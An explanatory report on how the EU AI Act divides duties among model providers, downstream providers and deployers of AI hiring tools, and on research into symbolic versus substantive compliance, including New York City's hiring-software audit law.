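# How firms that build on general-purpose AI comply with safety rules

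## Who builds on general-purpose AI models, and what the law asks of them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many products. Large language models, which read and write text, are the best-known kind. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies do it. Far more firms rent access to a finished model, or download one, and build a product on it, such as a customer-service chatbot, a tool that summarises medical notes or a program that sorts job applications. Even more firms buy those products and use them in their daily work.

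The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on all of these firms. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. It also sets transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic media, and separate rules for the general-purpose models themselves. Lawyers call this kind of law a value-chain rule because it divides duties among the firms involved, from a model's training to its final use. It is an open question whether firms further down the chain respond by making their products safer or mostly by producing paperwork, and answering it requires knowing which duties each firm has.

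### One product, three firms

A company might build a CV-screening assistant on a large language model that it rents over the internet. It writes instructions that make the model compare applications with a job description, adds a web page where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates, and sells subscriptions to employers.

The AI Act classifies firms by what they do. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the definitions. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

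The company that trained the language model is the model provider. The screening company is the system's provider, and it is a downstream provider because it builds on someone else's model and sells the result under its own name. The employer is the deployer. "Downstream firm" is a convenient term for the screening company, the employer and anyone who modifies the model along the way.

One firm can be both provider and deployer. The screening company is both if it uses its own assistant to hire its own staff. So is an employer whose IT department rents the language model directly and builds an in-house ranking tool, because "putting into service" includes supply for a firm's own use. Such an employer may not realize that it is legally the provider of a recruitment system as well as a customer of the model provider. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people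 in the EU use the system's output.

The assistant in this example counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, includes CV screening tools among its employment examples. Annex III has exceptions that firms can argue over. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

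### How a firm changes role

A deployer can become a provider without writing any software. *Article 25*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists three ways to become a provider.

The simplest case is rebranding. A staffing agency that licenses the screening assistant and offers it to clients under its own name becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The agency and the screening company can split the compliance work differently by contract.

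A firm also becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the original provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. An employer that adjusts a setting described in the manual does not become a provider, but one that adds a module for scoring recorded interviews probably does.

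The third route is a change of purpose, and it is the one a firm is most likely to take without realizing it. For example, an HR department might subscribe to a general chatbot that is not high-risk because its provider sells it for drafting and research. If a recruiter starts pasting in applications and asking for a ranking, the employer has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), the employer then becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

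In all three cases the original firm stops being the provider of that particular system but has to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In the chatbot case, one clear sentence in the terms of use could leave the HR department with a provider's duties but no right to the documents it would need to fulfil them.

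A different test applies to firms that modify the model itself. Many downstream firms fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model a little further on their own data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat such a firm as a model provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute, or total calculation, that went into training the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a fixed threshold applies if the firm does not know that figure and cannot estimate it. For models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models with the widest possible effects, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23.

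A rough calculation shows how high that is. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Say the screening company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 CVs of a thousand tokens each:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

The lower of the two fallback limits is about 3.3 × 10^22, nearly 800 times as much. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act acknowledges this result, saying that modifiers become model providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that even then they have to document only the modification. But compute is a crude proxy for risk. Researchers have removed the safety training from models with very small amounts of fine-tuning, so a firm can drastically change how a model behaves and stay far below the limit.

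The screening company remains the provider of a high-risk system whether or not it fine-tunes the model, so staying below the threshold doesn't remove its duties in that role. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press report, describes the normal split, in which the upstream firm keeps the duties attached to the model and the firm that integrates it takes on those attached to the system. However, if the model's developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU takes on the model duties as well.

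### The duties and who owes them

The dates in this table are those for Annex III systems such as the screening assistant.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model for firms that build on it (Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII) | Model provider | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Article 16) | Provider of the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| Written agreement on information and technical access (Article 25(4)) | Provider of the system and its suppliers, including the model provider | From 2 December 2027 |
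| Use according to instructions, human oversight, monitoring, logs (Article 26) | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers, mainly public bodies and firms providing public services | From 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a person is dealing with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | Provider of the system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content (Article 50(2)) | Provider of the system | Since 2 August 2026; for older systems, since 2 December 2026 |
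| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)) | Deployer | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and some published text (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |

Under Article 53(1)(b), the model provider must give firms that want to integrate its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents: the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, the technical means needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. None of these items is a test result for a particular use, so the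 screening company won't learn from them whether the model ranks women's CVs lower than men's.

The screening company therefore has the heaviest obligations. As the provider of a high-risk system, it must run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and instructions for use, design the product so that a human can oversee it, reach suitable levels of accuracy and security, and keep a quality management system. Before selling the product, it must also assess the product's conformity itself, because among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor.

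Article 25(4) is meant to fill the gap between what a model provider publishes and what the screening company needs. The provider and the screening company must have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the screening company needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, the article requires a firm that downloads an open model from a public website to have a written agreement with whoever released it.

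The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the employer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. It must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents. Under the Act, these include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants can count.

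Employers must give two kinds of notice. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Under a separate paragraph, a deployer whose Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. This covers job applicants, who are not yet workers.

An inspector can easily check whether an employer has kept six months of logs, but oversight is much harder to verify. Article 26 sets no minimum time per application and no test of whether the overseer ever disagrees with the ranking, so an employer can name a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the system and then give that recruiter four hundred candidates to review in one morning.

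Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the screening assistant must therefore complete one, while a supermarket chain that buys the same product need not. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be harmed and how, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse or cross-refer to parts of any data protection impact assessment they have already written. It also requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, to produce a questionnaire template, if necessary as an automated tool. These changes save effort, but they also make it easier to complete the assessment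 without thinking about the system.

The provider of an AI system is responsible for the chatbot notice in Article 50(1). If the screening assistant has a chat window where applicants answer questions, the screening company must design it so that applicants know from the start that they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. The employer has no such duty, and neither does the model provider unless it also sells the chat product. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits the duty to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with a person, which excludes a ranking engine that reads files in the background.

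System providers must also put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. The full text of the rule, in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, makes exceptions for standard editing help and for output that does not substantially alter the user's input. A voluntary code of practice gives providers and deployers a recognised way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. The European Commission warns that firms outside the code may face more requests for information.

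Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation that such a system is operating. Article 50(4) requires them to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If the employer publishes a recruitment video featuring a synthetic version of its chief executive, it must label the video. It can't rely on the invisible mark that the video tool embedded, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software.

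### What applies now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and changed its timetable shortly before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

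The regulation's largest effect is to delay the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses, which include hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The reasons stated in the regulation are that the technical standards firms were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to check the firms.

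A second provision may matter just as much to the screening company. High-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The test applies to the type and model of system, so if the company lawfully sells one unit before that date, it can keep selling the same design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption rewards firms for launching early and then leaving the design alone. But a product built on a rented language model may not stay unchanged for long, because model providers retire old versions and push customers to new ones. The number of screening tools the rules cover in 2028 could depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

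The amendment also weakened Article 4. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. An employer that runs a sensible training session has probably complied, even if its recruiters later forget what they learned.

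As of early December 2026, the screening company and its customers must meet the literacy duty, follow the Article 50 rules and avoid the prohibited practices. The grace period for marking the output of older generative systems ended on 2 December. The model provider's information duty has applied for more than a year, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The duties that most directly affect whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly will not apply for another year.

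### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine for breaching a prohibition is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other failures, including breaches of Article 26, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, according to Agent Liability EU's *The Act*, an unofficial guide. The same maximum applies to Article 50. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies. A screening company with a turnover of €4 million therefore faces at most €120,000 for a breach in this tier, while a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion that breaches its duties when using the company's product could face €60 million.

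The 2026 amendment added breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to this tier, so once those provisions apply, a supplier that refuses to cooperate or to sign a written agreement risks a fine of its own. Penalties for breaching Articles 4 and 27, which are not in this tier, depend on each member state's law, so a firm that skips its impact assessment may face quite different consequences in different countries.

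National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each member state, supervise most downstream firms. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also has sole charge of systems built on such a model by the same company or corporate group that made the model, with some exceptions for areas such as regulated products and law enforcement. It alone also supervises systems integrated into the very largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority therefore supervises a screening assistant from an independent company. If the model provider launched an identical product, the AI Office would supervise it, but national authorities would still supervise the employers using it. The AI Office can fine the firms it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the general list.

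Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, including a rejected applicant, may also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces.

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). At least part of the Commission's early attention has gone to model providers. By late November, it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

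### Deployers under American state law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Act, but some states regulate firms that use AI. Colorado's 2024 statute, SB 24-205, came closest to the European design. It required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, carry out impact assessments, notify the people affected and offer an appeal against adverse decisions. The legislature later delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. This gave the 2026 session time to rewrite it, so the 2024 text may not reflect what Colorado requires of employers in late 2026. Illinois took a narrower approach. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has barred uses that have a discriminatory effect. California's civil rights regulations have required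 employers since October 2025 to keep records from automated hiring tools for four years. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools. An employer that uses the same screening assistant in Lyon, Chicago and Los Angeles could therefore have different duties in each city.

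## Compliance on paper and compliance in substance

Nearly every duty in the AI Act produces a document. The screening company writes a risk management file and instructions for use, and the employer names an overseer and keeps logs. An inspector can learn from these documents what the two firms wrote down, but not necessarily whether anyone treats applicants differently as a result. Sociologists have studied this gap between paperwork and practice in other organisations for almost fifty years.

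Substantive compliance is a change in what a firm does that serves the rule's purpose. Symbolic compliance is the adoption of policies, offices, documents or notices that signal obedience while practice changes little. In the classic account, published in 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work, a separation sociologists call decoupling.

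*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, a firm adopts a policy but does not carry it out. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) calls this the "classic" notion. In means-ends decoupling, the firm carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its aim. Bromley and Powell pointed to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organisations to bring practice into line with policy. An organisation under that pressure can become very good at following its procedures without anyone asking whether they work. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on corporate social responsibility to shift its focus from whether companies carry out their programmes to how those programmes affect the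 environment and society.

### Two firms with the same file

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell CV-screening assistants. Their compliance files are identical apart from the names, because both started from the same template. Each file contains a policy of testing every release for differences between groups of applicants, the name of a responsible manager, a list of staff who attended training, and a manual telling employers to have a recruiter review every ranking.

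Alder's engineers ran the test and found that the assistant marked down CVs with a gap of more than a year, which pushed mothers returning to work down the list. They changed how it handles gaps, tested it again and released the new version three weeks late. Birch released its assistant on time, and it still marks down CVs with such gaps.

If nobody at Birch ran the test, this is policy-practice decoupling. But if Birch's engineers ran it before every release, and it only swaps men's and women's first names on otherwise identical CVs, it can't detect a penalty for career gaps. Birch then did everything its policy promised and applicants are no better off, which is means-ends decoupling. An unannounced inspection would catch missing tests but not a bad one, because the inspector would find a complete set of results. Detailed, uniform testing rules could make things worse if they require every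 firm to use the same bad test.

Whether a firm changed its product is also an imperfect sign of compliance in substance. If Birch's assistant had never penalised career gaps, Birch would have had nothing to fix. Alder's three weeks of work on its new version helped nobody if that version still ranks returning mothers as low as the old one did.

Symbolic compliance is easy to confuse with open violation, honest error and lawful minimalism. A company that sells a high-risk system with no risk file is in open violation and makes no attempt to look obedient. An engineer who tests last month's version by mistake has made an honest error. From outside, this looks the same as a test that nobody meant to run properly, and the best clue is how the firm reacts when someone points it out. In lawful minimalism, a firm does exactly what the rule demands and no more, as with the single training session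 that probably satisfies Article 4. The employer's records of the session are accurate, and if it taught recruiters nothing useful, the rule is more to blame than the employer.

None of these definitions of decoupling depends on bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than the firm did, managers tended to fake compliance. Where stakeholders wanted incompatible things, decoupling could happen without anyone planning it. A screening company plausibly faces both conditions. Its customers can't see inside the product, and they want a shortlist quickly, while the law calls for someone to review it carefully.

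### How a policy becomes proof of obedience

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, drew on American civil rights law to develop a theory of how symbolic compliance spreads across an economy and eventually changes the law.

The theory starts with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. Edelman wrote about how organisations responded in a 1992 article, which is summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a scholars' podcast page. She argues that employers have to work out for themselves what a law means when it is ambiguous, when it regulates their procedures, and when its enforcement is weak.

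Employers respond to antidiscrimination law by creating something visible, such as an equal opportunity office, an antidiscrimination policy or a grievance procedure. If one employer's arrangement survives a legal challenge, or never attracts one, other employers copy it. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) traced when 52 organisations adopted various personnel practices. She concluded that the civil rights laws of the 1960s had created a climate in which arbitrary management looked illegitimate, so employers extended formal procedures to their workers.

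The people who run these structures then describe their purpose differently. Dobbin and Sutton (1998) followed 279 organisations and found that new employment laws led them to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. Over time, middle managers stopped connecting the departments with public policy and justified them in purely economic terms. The original aim can also become less clear. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes managers turning antidiscrimination into "diversity", which could include differences in how people dress, and treating racism and sexism as personality conflicts or failures of communication.

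In the last step, the courts accept the structures as evidence that the employer obeyed the law. No federal employment discrimination statute explicitly requires an employer to have a particular office or procedure. But lawyers present the structures to judges as signs of good faith, and judges, many of whom have led or represented large organisations, find that natural. Edelman called the whole process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

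In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They sorted the opinions in a legal database by date and took every fiftieth. Trained law students coded how judges treated 45 types of structure. They recorded "deference" when a judge used a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate.

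Krieger and colleagues give the example of *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which the employer's policy told an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. The policy also gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". By contrast, the employee won in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), where an employer had refused to promote a woman because of a rule against nepotism. The court looked at how the employer used the rule, which it had often not applied to men whose wives worked there.

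Krieger and colleagues found that deference became more common over the period. It appeared in 20 to 30 percent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeal courts it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds, so an even chance would fall to about one in four. When judges did scrutinise a structure and found it adequate, the odds fell by about 70 percent. An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as one that a judge had examined and approved. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

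These figures don't prove that deference decided the cases. A judge who has already decided for the employer might mention the grievance procedure only afterwards, to complete the opinion. Krieger and colleagues admit that written opinions can't show whether this happened, but they have two reasons to doubt that it explains the whole association. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial in cases of intentional discrimination, where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

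Edelman and colleagues found that courts were most likely to defer to employers' compliance structures when the employee lacked clout and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as the employer's intent. A rejected applicant who suspects a ranking system is in much the same position. An important difference is that the AI Act prescribes compliance structures from the outset, whereas American employers invented theirs and the courts came to accept them over decades. The Act also sets requirements for the product itself, such as accuracy, so an authority that accepted the paperwork alone would be applying only part of the law.

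### Privacy offices

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy. He asked why people's privacy seemed to be in more danger than ever when privacy laws had never seemed stronger. He drew on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at compliance vendors, as well as product demonstrations, webinars and blogs.

Waldman's answer follows Edelman's steps. A law sets broad aims, and companies appoint privacy officers and produce policies and assessments that show attention to it. "Mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections," Waldman wrote, quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies plenty of room to do this. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) points out that the GDPR explicitly relies on in-house professionals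 to interpret the law, monitor the company and keep it compliant. The cookie banner is the best-known product of this system.

Interviews can show how a privacy office loses its purpose but not how often that happens, and Waldman has no equivalent of the 1,024 court opinions. The privacy scholar who conducted TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* said people in the field must reckon with the critique, but also held that many privacy laws and company privacy programmes are generally a good thing. Settling that disagreement would require measuring how much privacy people had before and after a company set up its programme. Research on workplace discrimination has a comparable before-and-after measure.

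### Structures that changed the numbers

Medium-sized and large American employers must report the race and sex of their workforce to the federal government every year. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) uses these reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combines them with a survey, usually answered by a personnel manager, of which of seven diversity programmes each workplace had adopted and when. The paper's statistical model compares each workplace before and after adoption, and controls for general trends, the size of the workplace, the local labour market and legal action against the employer.

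The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager came from each group.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear effect | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear effect | −7% | no clear effect |
| Diversity ratings in managers' appraisals | +6% | no clear effect | −8% |
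| Networking programme | +8% | no clear effect | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | no clear effect | +24% | no clear effect |

The plans, committees and staff all make a particular person or group responsible for progress. They were the only programmes that helped at least two of the three groups and harmed none. Training, which tries to change how individual managers think, had no measurable effect for white women or black men and was followed by a decline for black women. Yet 39 percent of the workplaces had training by 2002, while 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time diversity staff.

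Even the good results were small in absolute terms. Black women held 1.4 percent of management jobs in workplaces that later set up a committee, and the committee raised that to about 1.8 percent.

Training worked better where someone was responsible for the outcome. Federal contractors are subject to affirmative action rules and typically assign compliance to a manager. Among them, the odds rose after training by about 11 percent for white women and 9 percent for black men. Among other employers, the odds fell by about 9 percent for white women and 11 percent for black women. Similar training could therefore help or backfire, depending on the organisation.

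Employers chose whether to adopt these programmes, so the study can't rule out other causes as an experiment could. Kalev and colleagues checked whether something shortly before adoption, such as a looming lawsuit, explained both the programme and the hiring. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted each programme, and the results held in both checks. Even so, part of the pattern could be due to new chief executives who both set up committees and promoted more women.

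For firms under the AI Act, the finding suggests that Article 4 training will do little on its own. Duties that put a named person in charge look more promising, though they only loosely resemble the American arrangement. The American rules require an affirmative action officer to have "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Article 26 gives the human overseer of a hiring tool authority, training and competence, but not access to top management. The overseer also looks at one ranking at a time, while an affirmative action officer reviews the whole workforce each year against written goals. An employer would come closer to the arrangement that worked if it made someone responsible for the tool's overall results and gave them the power to stop using it. It would also have to collect those results itself, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the annual workforce report.

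### Can a symbol become real?

Officers whom a company appoints to impress a judge sometimes do the job anyway. They still read the complaints that come in, meet officers from other companies and may believe in the aim. Kalev and colleagues cite 1999 work by Edelman and Stephen Petterson, which found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own but did expand recruitment programmes aimed at women and minorities, and that those programmes improved diversity. In the data from the 708 workplaces, targeted recruitment was associated with increases of 10 to 14 percent in the odds for all three groups. Dobbin and Sutton's finding can also be read hopefully, because managers who defend an office on business grounds have a reason to keep it when the government loses interest.

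There is little evidence, however, that compliance structures that exist only on paper gain substance over time. Kalev and colleagues estimated each programme's average effect over its whole life, so their main figures can't show gradual improvement. Their findings stayed the same when they measured outcomes two, three or four years after a programme was in place instead of one. Krieger and colleagues also describe compliance offices that never receive real authority over important decisions, and even committed staff can do little in that position.

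Outside pressure seems to help. In the 2006 study, a federal contract alone did not improve any group's position, but a government compliance review raised the odds by about 8 percent for both white women and black men. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) found that such reviews produced more lasting change than lawsuits, though the effect depended on the regulatory climate at the time.

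### What an outsider can look for

Alder and Birch have the same file, so an outsider needs evidence that would be hard for Birch to fake. The record of a failed test is a good place to start. Alder can produce one, along with records of the change its engineers made, the second test and the delayed release date. If Birch skipped its tests, it has no such records, or only passes dated after the launch. A firm with only passes may have a good product, but then it should be able to explain what result would have counted as a failure.

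It is more useful to ask which release the responsible manager last delayed, or which customer's use of the product they refused to support, than to ask for their job title. Grievance procedures need the same scrutiny after *Leopold*, including who receives a complaint and what happened to the last ten. An empty complaints register is hard to interpret, because applicants may have had no grounds for complaint or may not have known that software ranked them.

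Logs can provide evidence of human oversight if the system records what the reviewer does. A recruiter who reviews 400 candidates in four hours spends an average of 36 seconds on each. If that recruiter also agrees with every ranking, either the assistant is nearly perfect or the recruiter is not really reviewing its rankings. An employer or an authority can find out which by inserting a few deliberately misranked applications and counting how many the recruiter catches.

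These checks show whether a firm does what its policy describes. A firm with means-ends decoupling will pass most of them, because the tests took place, the manager had authority and the recruiter read every file. To catch the problem, someone has to measure the result. An authority, a customer or a researcher could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year career gap and compare where the assistant puts them. This test requires access to the product but not the compliance file, and it would take an afternoon to tell Alder from Birch.

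It is also harder to game than the figures a firm reports about itself. If authorities judged oversight by how often recruiters overrule the system, an employer could tell its recruiters to overturn one ranking in fifty, regardless of the applications.

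## Deciding that a rule does not apply

Unlike Alder and Birch, the two screening companies with identical compliance files, a firm that decides the law does not cover its product writes no file, so an inspector has nothing to read.

Most technology laws let firms decide, at least at first, whether a rule applies to them. An authority cannot examine every product to see which ones its rules cover, so each firm compares the legal definitions with what it does and draws its own conclusion, a process called self-classification. The AI Act also relies on this process. The provider of a system in one of the Annex III areas may conclude that an exception applies, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which should exclude a tool that ranks applicants, but the provider still decides whether its tool profiles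 people.

The best evidence on how firms use this freedom comes from New York City, where a law on hiring software has applied since July 2023. Two research teams and the state's auditors have looked for the results.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one.

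The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its implementing rule, posted on the city's website as *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), took effect on 5 July 2023. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law does not forbid biased tools. The rule includes a sample audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that sample, Asian women score above the median only a third as often as the highest-scoring groups. An employer that published results like these would meet its audit duty, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

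The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The rule limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. According to a legal note in the National Law Review, a tool is probably covered only if its output is the main or only factor in the decision.

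Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100, with 40 points for the software's rating, 30 for a recruiter's reading of the CV and 30 for experience. The law applies because the software's rating counts for more than any other factor. If the employer changes the split to 35, 35 and 30, the software's rating counts the same as the recruiter's, and the employer no longer needs an audit or a notice, even though the software is the same and most applicants would probably finish in much the same order.

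Nobody outside the company can see those weights. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers can use an identical model and have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. The law could therefore protect a job seeker at only one of them.

The official weights may also be a poor measure of the software's influence. If the software ranks 400 applications and the recruiter opens only the top 50, the software alone has rejected 350 people, whatever weight the hiring policy gives its ranking. The city seems to have anticipated this, because its rule includes an example of an employer that uses a tool only to screen CVs at an early stage and still needs an audit. But an employer can always reply that its recruiters were free to look at the other applications.

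Vendors have no duties under the law, even though most employers lease these tools from them. Wright and colleagues give two reasons. A city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, and American employment law has traditionally focused on the employer's decision. As a result, neither the party with the legal duty nor the auditor it hires can usually inspect the product's inner workings. The AI Act is better designed in this respect because it puts the heaviest duties on the provider, and an employer can't remove those by rewriting its own scoring sheet. New York's experience is therefore a better guide to how deployers will behave under the Act than to how providers will.

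### Null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results provide little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

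The students and the follow-up checks found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both documents.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so we can't conclude that 95% of them broke it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no sign that a firm has complied, but can't call that a violation because they lack the information to tell whether the rule covers the firm. The term describes only what the public knows, since the firm is still either obeying the law or breaking it.

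The study lists seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. Some are entirely innocent, as the second column shows.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not on notices, but the audit summary must still be online |
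| It has published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and is keeping it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, then emailed the employers to ask what the students might have missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits that the students had overlooked. Some of the 23 may have had no hiring software, while others may have had software but been advised by lawyers that the law did not cover their use of it.

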